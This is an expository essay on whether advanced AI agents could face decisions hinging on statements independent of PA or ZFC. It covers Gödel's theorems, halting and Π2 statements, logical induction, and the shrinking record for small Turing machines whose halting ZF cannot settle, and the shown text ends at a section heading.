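# Will advanced AI meet mathematically independent questions that matter for its decisions?

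## What it means for a question to be independent of the axioms

A statement is independent of a set of axioms when neither it nor its negation follows from them. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any workable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some statements independent. Later work found independent statements in many other fields. *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (Koellner, 2011) lists questions from analysis, combinatorics and group theory that the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle. Some claims about computer programs are independent too, because a claim such as "this program never stops" translates into a claim about whole numbers.

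An advanced AI may have to decide whether to start a program that might never finish, or whether to hand control to a successor it has built. Some of these choices depend on whether a mathematical statement is true, and in principle that statement could be one that the usual axioms neither prove nor disprove. How likely this is depends a good deal on which kinds of statement can be independent of the axioms.

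### Formal proof and the standard axioms

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, both precise enough for a computer to apply. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. A program can therefore check any proposed proof. It can also generate every proof by going through all strings of symbols in order and keeping those that pass the check. Logicians say that a theory "proves" a statement when there is a proof of it from the theory's axioms, whether or not anyone has found it.

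The two theories that matter most here are Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA is the standard theory of the natural numbers. It consists of seven basic axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Without induction, the seven axioms form a much weaker theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which cannot prove that x + y = y + x for all numbers. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is much stronger than PA, and mathematicians can carry out nearly all of mathematics in it. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) point out in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* that ZF and ZFC prove the same statements of arithmetic, so the difference does not matter for questions about programs.

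A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless because every statement follows from a contradiction. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. In arithmetic, for example, if a sound theory proves that a machine halts, then the machine does halt when run (Aaronson 2018, *Incompleteness ex machina*). Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

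### Gödel's two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, says that every consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statement neither provable nor refutable. Q is already enough arithmetic. Gödel's 1931 proof coded formulas and proofs as numbers. *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (Oberhoff 2019) gives a version that uses programs, which is easier to follow. Let F be a theory, and let P be a program that receives the code of a program A. P goes through all possible strings in order and halts if it finds a proof in F that A, run on its own code, never halts. Let G be the run of P on its own code. If F proves that G never halts, then P finds the proof and halts. The record of its steps yields a second proof in F, that G does halt, so F is inconsistent. Suppose instead that F proves that G halts. If F is consistent, it has no proof that G never halts,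 so P searches forever and F has proved a falsehood. A sound theory therefore proves neither claim, and G in fact runs forever. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different statement, roughly "every proof of this statement has a shorter disproof", for which the theory needs only to be consistent, not sound.

The second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent theory with slightly more arithmetic than Q proves its own consistency. "F is consistent" can be written as a statement about numbers, namely that no number encodes a proof in F that 0 = 1. The first half of the argument above showed that if F is consistent, G never halts, and this reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside F. So if F also proved its own consistency, it would prove that G never halts, which a consistent F cannot do. Löb's theorem, a closely related result, limits what an agent that relies on proofs can establish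 about its own reliability.

PA, then, does not prove that PA is consistent. ZF does, because it asserts that an infinite set exists, and from this one can build the natural numbers as a structure in which all the axioms of PA hold. But ZF does not prove its own consistency. Independence is always relative to a theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against the common reading that Gödel found truths nobody can ever prove. Anyone can prove an independent statement by adopting it as an axiom, but it is harder to find a good reason to believe the axiom, since a consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, if PA is consistent, then so is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent", because a contradiction in the extended theory would give a proof in PA of PA's own consistency. Yet the extended theory proves that a search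 for a contradiction in PA will succeed, and anyone who acted on that prediction would wait forever for the search to end.

In some useful theories, the axioms settle every question that the theory's language can express. Examples include the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication, elementary Euclidean geometry and, perhaps surprisingly, the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations. Incompleteness requires a theory that can use whole numbers to encode the steps of a computation.

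### Undecidable, independent and merely open

Mathematicians use the word "undecidable" in two senses, which Poonen (2012) distinguishes in *Undecidable problems*. In one sense, a family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm does this. If one did, we could use it to write a program H that, given the code of any program, halts exactly when that program does not halt on its own code. H would then halt on its own code if and only if it does not halt on its own code, which is impossible.

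A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable in this sense, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. It can still be undecidable in the other sense, that is, independent of a particular theory.

An unanswered question is not necessarily undecidable in either sense. Fermat's Last Theorem was open for more than three centuries before it was proved. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In 2018, Aaronson listed it among the major open questions that might, for all anyone knew, be independent.

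The undecidability of halting does, however, guarantee that independent statements exist. Suppose that a consistent theory, strong enough to reproduce the steps of a computation, could prove of every program that runs forever that it never halts. We could then decide whether any given program halts by running it while searching through all the theory's proofs for one that it never halts. Eventually, either the program would stop or the proof would turn up. Turing showed that no method can decide halting, so for any such theory, some programs run forever without the theory proving it. Poonen observes that there must be infinitely many of these programs, because an algorithm could handle a finite number of exceptions from a list.

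The converse fails, since a problem can be decidable even when ZFC cannot prove the answer to some of its instances. A recent result in physics is a clear example. A quantum system on a square grid is frustration-free if some state of it minimises the energy of every local interaction at once. The problem is to determine from the interactions whether a system is frustration-free on grids of every size. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, proves that for each number d of basis states per site there is a cutoff size such that a system that is frustration-free on the grid of that size is frustration-free on all of them. For each d, an algorithm can therefore decide the problem by checking that one grid. He also constructs a system that encodes a search for contradictions in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, this system is frustration-free, but ZFC cannot prove that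 it is. The two results are compatible because no algorithm computes a cutoff from d. For the d of the constructed system, ZFC proves that a cutoff exists but does not prove that any particular number is a cutoff, so it cannot establish which grid size is enough to check.

### Halting, universal and Π2 statements

Whether independence leaves the truth of a statement in doubt depends on the statement's logical form, and three forms cover most questions about programs.

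A halting statement says that a given program stops. If it is true, even Robinson arithmetic (Q), which has no induction axioms, proves it. The proof lists the states of the machine from start to finish, coded as numbers, and verifies that each follows from the one before. Each verification requires only sums and products of particular numbers, which Q can calculate from its axioms. For instance, Q proves 2 + 2 = 4 using x + 0 = x and the rule that x plus the successor of y is the successor of x + y. The proof that a program halts may be enormous, since it is at least as long as the run.

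A universal statement, or Π1 statement, is a claim that every natural number passes some mechanical check. "This program never halts" is one, because it means that for every n the program is still running after n steps. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, is another. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, turns it into the question of whether a program ever halts, where the program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts only if it finds a number that is not such a sum.

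If a universal statement is false, some number fails the check, and the program looking for that number will halt. Q proves every true halting statement, so it refutes every false universal statement. A universal statement that is independent of Q, or of any theory that includes Q, such as PA or ZFC, must therefore be true. For example, a proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC would also show that every even number from 4 upwards is a sum of two primes. Likewise, an independent halting statement must be false, so the program runs forever.

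Poonen explains why showing that a statement is true but unprovable in ZFC does not amount to proving it in ZFC. Assume that ZFC is consistent and proves only truths about integers. Then there is a particular polynomial equation for which ZFC proves neither that it has an integer solution nor that it has none. The equation has no solution, since a solution would itself prove that one exists. This argument can be carried out in ZFC, but it proves only that the equation has no solution if the assumptions hold. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove that they do. A long, fruitless search for a proof does not establish that a question is independent.

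The inference from independence to truth fails for Π2 statements, which claim that for every number there is another passing a mechanical check. "This program halts on every input" has this form because it claims that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. A counterexample would be an input on which the program runs forever, and a theory may be unable to prove that it does. Two programs show that such a statement can be independent whether it is true or false. Let G be the run from the proof of Gödel's first theorem, with ZFC as the theory, and assume that ZFC is sound for arithmetic. The first program ignores its input and carries out G. It halts on no input, but ZFC cannot refute the claim that it halts on every input, because that would mean proving that G runs forever. The second program, on input n, carries out n steps of G, then stops if G is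 still running and loops forever otherwise. It halts on every input, but ZFC cannot prove this, because that would also mean proving that G runs forever.

There are more natural examples of statements whose independence gives no information about whether they are true. *Is the twin prime conjecture independent of Peano Arithmetic?* (2021) constructs a statement of arithmetic that ZF proves is both independent of PA and equivalent to the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Knowing that the statement is independent of PA doesn't help settle the twin prime conjecture.

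### Two sources of independence

Known independence results come from two quite different techniques. Gödel's technique encodes facts about proofs or computations, and it yields independent statements about numbers and programs. Forcing, which Paul Cohen invented in 1963, yields independent statements about infinite sets. It starts from a universe of sets in which the axioms hold and adds new sets so that the axioms remain true but the statement in question changes its truth value. Cohen used it to show that ZFC does not prove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about how many real numbers there are. Gödel had already shown that ZFC does not refute the hypothesis, using a smaller universe built only from definable sets.

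Neither construction changes the natural numbers. A program that runs forever in the original universe also runs forever in the enlarged one, so forcing cannot show that a claim about a program's behaviour is independent. The two kinds of independence also differ in what a person has reason to believe. Anyone who trusts a theory has a reason to accept its Gödel sentence, the unprovable statement that Gödel's method constructs for it. For the continuum hypothesis, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no indication of whether it is true, false or perhaps without a truth value.

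Logicians rank theories by consistency strength, placing one theory above another if it can prove the other free of contradiction. ZF ranks above PA, but adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC does not increase its strength. Theories stronger than ZFC usually come from adding large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain very large infinite sets exist. *The Landscape of Large Cardinals* (Srivastava, 2022) defines these sets as ones so large that their existence implies the consistency of ZFC. One of the weakest of these axioms asserts that there is an inaccessible cardinal. Such a cardinal marks a level of the universe of sets at which all the axioms of ZFC hold, so ZFC cannot contain a contradiction (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Independence and Large Cardinals*). Someone who accepts this axiom can therefore prove that a program searching ZFC for a contradiction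 will run forever, which ZFC alone cannot prove if it is consistent. The strengthened theory, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency either.

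## When an unprovable statement can change a decision

An agent choosing between actions needs to know only the mathematical truths that affect which action is best. For many independent statements, it can find the best action without knowing whether they are true.

### A test for decision-relevance

Suppose an agent must pick one of several actions, and let φ be a mathematical statement. For each action, the agent works out the expected payoff if φ is true and if φ is false. The statement is decision-relevant if no action is best in both cases. If one action is best either way, the agent can take it and ignore φ.

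The same comparison puts a price on the answer. If p is the agent's probability that φ is true, then knowing the answer before choosing is worth

p × (best payoff if φ is true) + (1 − p) × (best payoff if φ is false) − (best expected payoff without knowing).

When p is strictly between 0 and 1, this quantity is positive if φ is decision-relevant and zero otherwise.

Even if φ is decision-relevant and independent of the theory in which the agent reasons, the agent may still find the best action by answering another question that the theory does settle. Independence affects the decision only if the agent can find no such question.

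### The horizon argument

An agent's horizon is the number of steps, T, beyond which outcomes no longer affect its payoff. Suppose T is finite, the agent has finitely many actions, and its model of the world is a program. To evaluate an action, the agent runs the model for T steps and reads off the payoff. If the model includes chance events with at most k outcomes at each step, there are at most k^T possible histories, and the expected payoff is a finite sum over them.

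In principle, then, computation settles every question on which the agent's payoff depends. Even Robinson arithmetic (Q) can prove the answers. If a program halts, Q proves that it does, and if it does not halt within T steps, Q proves that from a list of the program's first T states, none of which is a halting state. No claim of this kind is independent of any consistent theory that includes Q.

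A horizon also reduces Π2 statements, such as "this program halts on every input", to a finite check. In T steps, a program can read at most T symbols of its input, so it runs identically for those steps on any two inputs whose first T symbols agree. We can therefore check whether it halts within T steps on every binary input by trying only the inputs of up to T symbols. There are fewer than 2^(T+1) of these, though that may still be far too many to try in practice.

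### An example: whether to deploy a controller

Suppose an agent must decide whether to deploy a controller, a program that operates a piece of equipment. Deploying it gains 10 if it keeps running for T steps and loses 1,000 if it halts within T steps. Leaving it off gains nothing. If the probability of halting within T steps is p, the expected payoff of deploying is 10(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 10 − 1,010p. The agent should therefore deploy when p is below 10/1,010, or about 1%.

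| What the controller does | Halts within T steps? | Ever halts? | Payoff from deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs forever | No | No | 10 |
| Halts after step T | No | Yes | 10 |
| Halts by step T | Yes | Yes | −1,000 |

The payoff depends only on whether the controller halts within T steps. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.5% to halting within T steps and 1.5% to halting later. Deploying then has an expected payoff of 4.95. If the agent instead asked whether the controller ever halts, it would compare 2% with the 1% threshold, refuse to deploy, and give up that expected gain.

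Whether the controller ever halts still matters to this decision, but only as evidence about the first T steps. If the agent learned that the controller will halt at some point, its probability of a halt within T steps would rise from 0.5% to 25%, and it should not deploy. Once the agent has run the first T steps and seen no halt, a later halt makes no difference to the decision. By the formula above, knowing whether the controller halts within T steps is worth 5 units to this agent, so it should run those steps in advance if doing so would lower its payoff by less than 5 units.

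Now suppose that ZFC neither proves nor refutes that the controller ever halts. A halting statement that is independent of ZFC is false, so the controller runs forever, and deploying it gains 10. The agent does not need to know this, because a run of T steps still shows that the controller does not halt within T steps. But ZFC contains no proof that the controller never halts, so the agent can't use a short one to cover all T steps at once.

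### Why the agent cannot count on learning that a question is independent

If the agent learned that ZFC does not settle whether the controller halts, it could deploy at once. ZFC itself cannot prove this. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so if ZFC fails to prove even one statement, it is consistent. This argument can be carried out in ZFC, so a ZFC proof that some statement is unprovable in ZFC would give a ZFC proof that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, such a proof exists only if ZFC is inconsistent.

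A more direct argument applies to universal statements. An independent one must be true, so a proof in ZFC of its independence would also prove the statement itself, which would then not be independent. Pascal Koiran made this point about equations in a comment on Aaronson's blog post *Floating in Platonic heaven* and concluded that a proof of independence must come from outside ZFC. In practice, mathematicians usually assume that ZFC is consistent and derive independence from that.

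An agent may well accept this assumption. For example, a controller that searches ZFC for a contradiction and halts only if it finds one will run forever if ZFC is consistent. An agent that is more than about 99% sure of ZFC's consistency should therefore deploy the controller, even if a halt at any time would mean a loss of 1,000.

There is also no general method for detecting independence. The forum post *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* imagines a device that correctly reports whether PA proves any given statement. Such a device would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. If it reports that PA proves that a program halts, the program halts. If it reports that PA does not prove this, the program runs forever, because PA proves every true halting statement. Commenters on the post added that the argument works only if PA proves no false halting statements.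 If PA were inconsistent, for instance, it would prove that every program halts, and the device's reports would not show which programs actually do.

No program solves the halting problem, so no program can do what this device does. An agent that has searched for a proof without success cannot tell, in general, whether the question is independent or a longer search would find a proof.

### Where the horizon argument stops helping

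The horizon argument can fail in three ways. The computation may be too large to carry out, and the shortest proof of the answer too long to write down. The agent's designers may have built it to act only on a proof, such as a proof that its successor is safe. Or the agent's model of the world may have no horizon, so that the agent's payoff depends on an infinite future.

An agent of the second kind has a problem that other agents don't. If running the controller's first T steps would take too much computation, an agent that can act on probabilities needs only a good estimate of whether the chance of a halt is above or below 1%. It might base this estimate on how similar programs have behaved, or on how long people have searched for a contradiction in ZFC without finding one.

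Standard probability theory does not explain how to form such estimates. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms must be certain of every theorem, including the value of the 87,653rd digit of π. Real reasoners are uncertain about that digit until they calculate it.

### Logical induction

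*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probability of a sentence φ on day n is that day's market price for a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover working from a theory such as PA slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

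A trader is a program designed to profit from mistakes in the prices. On each day n, it produces a betting strategy in computing time at most polynomial in n. The strategy specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on a given day by considering every way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems proved so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all these labellings, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day and make 50 cents on each once the theorem prover had proved the sentence. A market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it.

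The algorithm that achieves this works through a list of all the traders, including more of them each day. It caps each trader's losses with a budget, gives less weight to traders later in the list, and merges them into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Because the traders' strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The large trader's gains over all days therefore total at most $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large one would too, so no trader can exploit it.

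Continuity also lets the market price self-referential sentences. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price of 50 cents or more, no price would balance their orders. A continuous strategy has to pass through zero between buying and selling, so there is a price at which the trader does neither.

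### What logical induction says about programs that never halt

The theorems concern sequences of programs in which an algorithm can quickly write out the nth program, although that program may take far longer to run. If every program in such a sequence halts, the probability assigned on day n to the nth program halting approaches 1 as n grows. If the theory proves, for each program, that it never halts, this probability approaches 0.

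In the remaining case, none of the programs in a sequence ever halts, but the theory may be unable to prove this. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability assigned on day n to the nth program halting within f(n) steps approaches 0. But if the theory cannot prove that a particular program runs forever, the probability that it ever halts converges to a number above 0.

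The probability of an independent sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. It cannot converge to 0, because a trader could then exploit the market by buying one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some labelling that the theorem prover can never rule out. The limit is at least C × 2^(−κ), where C is a positive constant and κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. The limit is also at least that far below 1.

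If a program runs forever but PA cannot prove that it does, then the program halts in some structure that satisfies all the axioms of PA. It halts there after a nonstandard number of steps, meaning a number larger than every ordinary natural number. No theorem of PA rules out such structures, so a logical inductor over PA keeps some probability on the program halting.

The same split appears for consistency. For any computable function f, a logical inductor over PA comes to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that PA has no contradiction provable in f(n) symbols. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which restates these results, describes this as learning to trust PA's "finitary consistency". But the inductor's probability that PA has no contradiction provable at any length never approaches 1.

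This means that if the controller runs forever, the agent's probability of a halt within T steps eventually drops below 1% and stays there, whether or not the theory can prove that the controller runs forever. An agent with a horizon of T steps needs only this probability to decide. Without a horizon, a halt at any time means a loss of 1,000, so the agent must use the probability that the controller ever halts. If this settles at 2%, the agent will never deploy the controller, even though it would have run forever.

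A better algorithm could not remove this difficulty entirely. Ideally, a reasoner would approach certainty in every true universal statement as it checked more cases, keep its beliefs coherent in the limit, and leave some probability on whatever the theory does not refute. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable method can do all three. An agent can still adopt a new axiom if it has reason to. Conditioning a logical inductor over PA on "PA is consistent" produces a logical inductor over the stronger theory, and the probability that a search for a contradiction in PA ever halts goes to 0.

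### Objections to relying on logical induction

The most obvious objection is the amount of computation required. The algorithm finds its prices by brute-force search, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and say that it is not for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal for predicting observations that still inspired useful methods in statistics and machine learning. The algorithm also has no way to direct its computation toward the one question that an agent needs answered.

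A logical inductor's guarantees hold only in the long run, so more computing power would not solve every problem. For instance, a market that is a logical inductor would still be one if all its prices on day 23 were replaced with zeros. The logical induction criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the probability an agent gets from the market on the day it has to choose.

The agent cannot calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose an algorithm could calculate, for any sentence and any level below 100%, a day after which the sentence's price stays above that level if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether a given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. If it is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If it is not, its price converges to something below 100%, so for some level the price will be too low after the calculated day, which shows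 that the sentence is not a theorem. No algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory like PA, so no algorithm can calculate these waiting times.

Another objection is that bets on independent sentences never settle, because the theorem prover never proves or refutes them. The market still constrains how their prices relate to each other. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5, and once the theorem prover has proved "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining labelling. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader would exploit it. However, no payout ever moves the price of a single independent sentence towards the truth. The theorems about calibration, which say that claims priced at 80% are true about 80% of the time, cover only sentences that the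 theory proves or refutes.

This objection matters little for an agent with a finite horizon, since every bet on whether a program halts within T steps eventually settles. It is much more serious for an agent whose payoff depends on an infinite future, because the theorem prover will never produce evidence that confirms or corrects the probability the agent needs.

### Whether independent questions have answers

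To ask how probable an independent statement is, an agent has to suppose the statement is either true or false. Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about which independent statements have a truth value.

Aaronson distinguishes questions about programs from questions about infinite sets. In his view, a program either halts or does not, whatever axioms anyone adopts. A computer searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is a physical process whose outcome depends on whether the conjecture is true. He challenges readers to describe a physical process that depends on the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. He allows that the hypothesis might have a truth value, but holds that this truth value would have no consequences for people or the physical universe apart from those of the hypothesis's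 provability.

He defends definite answers to questions about programs with a regress argument. Suppose there were no fact about whether a program halts beyond what various theories prove about it. There would still need to be a fact about whether a theory such as ZFC proves that it halts. But ZFC proves this if and only if another program, which searches for the proof, halts, so there can be no fact about provability if there is none about halting.

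Aaronson also argues that no program's behaviour can depend on the axiom of choice. Suppose ZF proved that a certain program halts if and only if the axiom is true. If the program halted, ZF would prove that it halts and so would prove the axiom, but Cohen showed that ZF does not prove the axiom if ZF is consistent. The program therefore runs forever. This reasoning can be carried out in ZF plus the statement that ZF is consistent, so that theory would refute the axiom of choice. But the theory does not refute the axiom if it is consistent, so no such program exists.

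On Aaronson's view, an agent whose payoffs depend only on what programs do can ignore the continuum hypothesis. It might still care whether some theory proves the hypothesis, for instance if it has bet on a theorem prover's output, but that question is about what a program does.

A commenter raised the harder case of P versus NP. Aaronson explains that P = NP means there is a number x such that every number y passes a mechanical check together with x, so its truth isn't simply a matter of whether one ordinary program halts. The commenter wondered whether it might therefore have no effect on any computable process. For an agent with a horizon, the practical questions are finite anyway. Someone choosing an encryption key needs to know whether an attacker with a given budget could break a key of that length. Knowing that P = NP would not settle this, because even the fastest algorithm might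 be too slow to use.

The logician Solomon Feferman went further than Aaronson in doubting that the continuum hypothesis has an answer. In *Is the Continuum Hypothesis a Definite Mathematical Problem?* (2011), he argued that the natural numbers are a clear enough concept for statements about them to be true or false, but that the concept of an arbitrary set of natural numbers, on which the continuum hypothesis depends, is inherently vague. He suggested a formal test that uses a set theory in which "φ or not φ" is not automatically a theorem when φ involves concepts that may be indefinite. He conjectured that this theory does not prove "the continuum hypothesis is true or it is false", and Michael Rathjen proved the conjecture in 2016.

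If Feferman is right, an agent can sensibly assign a probability to a program's halting but not to the continuum hypothesis, because there is no fact about whether the hypothesis is true. A contract that paid out if the hypothesis were true would have undefined terms until the parties replaced that condition with a definite one, such as mathematicians adopting an axiom that implies the hypothesis.

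Joel David Hamkins holds that there are many universes of sets, each as real as the others. In *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012), he argues that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others, and that mathematicians have already answered the question by working out in detail how this happens. Forcing leads from any universe to one where the hypothesis is true and to another where it is false. Because forcing does not change the natural numbers, the same programs halt in all of these universes.

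Hamkins also proposes a more radical principle, that every universe is nonstandard relative to some other universe, even in its natural numbers. If so, a program could run forever in one universe and halt in another, after a number of steps that the first universe does not contain. Anyone who adopts this principle has to accept Aaronson's regress, because whether ZFC is consistent also varies between universes. An agent with no horizon would have no single fact on which to base its decision about the controller, but an agent with a horizon of, say, a million steps would still have one, because Q proves what the controller does in its first million steps and whatever Q proves is true in every universe.

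## Small programs whose halting set theory cannot settle

Some programs run forever although ZFC cannot prove that they do. How easily an agent could come across one depends partly on how short such a program can be. Nobody knows the length of the shortest, but researchers have been building shorter and shorter examples since 2016, and the shortest known one is about half a kilobyte.

### Busy beaver numbers

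Researchers write these programs as Turing machines, whose fixed, simple format makes sizes easy to compare. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. It has a set of states and a table with two entries for each state, one for each symbol it may read. An entry either halts the machine or specifies the symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and the next state.

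A machine with states A and B starts in A on a tape of zeros. In state A, it writes 1, moves right if it read 0 or left if it read 1, and switches to B. In state B, it halts if it reads 1. If it reads 0, it writes 1, moves left and switches to A. The machine halts on its sixth step and leaves four 1s on the tape.

In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó defined the busy beaver number BB(n) as the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts when started on a tape of zeros. *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (Aaronson, 2020) explains that each of the 2n entries in a machine's table is either "halt" or one of 4n combinations of symbol, direction and next state. This gives (4n + 1)^(2n) possible tables, so BB(n) is the largest number in a finite list of step counts. For two states there are 6,561 tables. No halting machine among them runs longer than the example above, so BB(2) = 6.

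No algorithm computes BB(n) for every n. If one did, we could find out whether any n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt. Any upper bound on BB(n) would work too, so no algorithm computes an upper bound for every n either.

### A machine that searches for a contradiction

Let M be a Turing machine that repeats these steps:

1. Write down the next string of symbols, in some fixed order that eventually reaches every string.
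2. Check whether the string is a proof in ZF.
3. If it is a proof and its last line is 0 = 1, halt. Otherwise go back to step 1.

M runs forever if and only if ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that M never halts. If ZF is also sound, it cannot prove that M halts either.

Suppose M has k states. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(k). If it proved that BB(k) is some number b, it could also verify that M is still running after b steps, and would therefore prove that M never halts. The same argument works for any n larger than k, so ZF settles only finitely many busy beaver numbers.

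A statement of BB(k)'s true value would be a powerful new axiom, because PA together with "BB(k) = b", where b is that value, proves that ZF is consistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page kept by an online community of busy beaver researchers, credits this observation to Oscar Cunningham.

### How the machine shrank

Writing M in the obvious way would take an enormous number of states. Yedidia used 340,943 in a 2015 thesis, and a year later Yedidia and Aaronson needed only 7,910. Their machine looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs rather than looking directly for a contradiction. The logician Harvey Friedman devised the statement, and its truth implies that ZFC is consistent.

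They saved most of their states with two encoding tricks. A compiler normally turns each command of a program into its own group of states. Their machine instead first writes the whole program onto the tape in a compact code, and a single group of states then reads and carries out the commands. The second trick is to store that code in the choice of next state. A table entry can write only one bit on the tape, but it can specify any of thousands of states as the next one, so that choice can hold far more information.

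| States | Date | Found by | Proof checked by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson | No |
| 748 | 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | No |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | No |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | No |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | No |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | No |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Yes |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Yes |
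| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Yes |

O'Rear went back to searching for contradictions directly, and the later machines do the same. They can save states by searching a theory with fewer or shorter axioms, provided it is consistent exactly when ZF is. For instance, the machines from 748 down to 432 states leave out the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that contain themselves. Ligocki and House, two busy beaver researchers, explain in answers to a colleague's questions why this is harmless. Without the axiom, one can still define the sets built up in stages from the empty set, and each line of any ZF proof can be reinterpreted as a claim about those sets alone. The reinterpreted axioms, including regularity, are all theorems of the smaller theory, so a contradiction in ZF would turn into a contradiction in that theory.

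The theory behind the 230-state machine of October 2026 seems to need only one axiom schema, a template that generates infinitely many axioms, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on the social network Mastodon.

Accepting the older results requires trusting complicated code. Ligocki found the machines down to 432 states believable but thought they could contain minor bugs, and knew of nobody who had tried to verify them formally. Friedman never published a proof of the independence result behind the 7,910-state machine. The three most recent machines have proofs in Rocq, software that checks formal proofs mechanically. Ketchersid and Reshetnikov used Claude to write the formal proofs for the 254-state and 215-state machines, and Glazer used both GPT and Claude for his.

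AI contributed earlier than the dates in the table suggest. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reports that on 22 September Mira announced a 387-state machine found with GPT-6 Astra, and had reduced it to 256 states by the end of that month.

### Machines for weaker and stronger theories

In February 2026, House built a 372-state machine whose halting PA cannot settle. He started from Wade's machine for ZF and replaced its axioms with a simpler set that is still strong enough to reproduce PA. A smaller machine, with 215 states, has since been built for ZF. ZF proves everything that PA proves, so PA also cannot settle whether the 215-state machine halts.

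An even smaller machine now exists for PA. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a report that on 16 November a contributor used ChatGPT to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations is inconsistent. New Foundations, an alternative set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937, contains all of PA, so PA cannot prove that this machine runs forever. ZF can prove this, because the same work shows that New Foundations is no stronger than a weakened form of ZF, which ZF proves consistent. The record for ZF remains 215 states.

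House also built a 493-state machine for ZFC plus the axiom that there are arbitrarily large subtle cardinals, which are large cardinals well beyond the inaccessible ones. This much stronger theory proves that the 215-state machine runs forever, but it cannot prove that the 493-state machine does. The number of states needed depends mainly on how briefly a theory's axioms can be written, and only loosely on how much the theory proves. For example, House's PA machine needed more states than today's ZF machine, although PA is far weaker.

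### The size in bits

A 215-state machine has 430 table entries. Each entry is one of 4 × 215 + 1 = 861 possibilities, so it takes log₂(861), or about 9.75, bits to record. The whole table takes about 4,200 bits, or 524 bytes. Renaming the states does not change what the machine does, so the order of the 214 states other than the starting state can be left out. There are 214! possible orders, so this saves about 1,350 bits. About 2,800 bits are therefore enough to specify the machine's behaviour, which is less than a typical paragraph of English text takes up on a computer.

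So independence from ZF does not require a large program. But 215 is only an upper limit, and people reached it by deliberately writing the smallest program they could to search for contradictions.

### Five and six states

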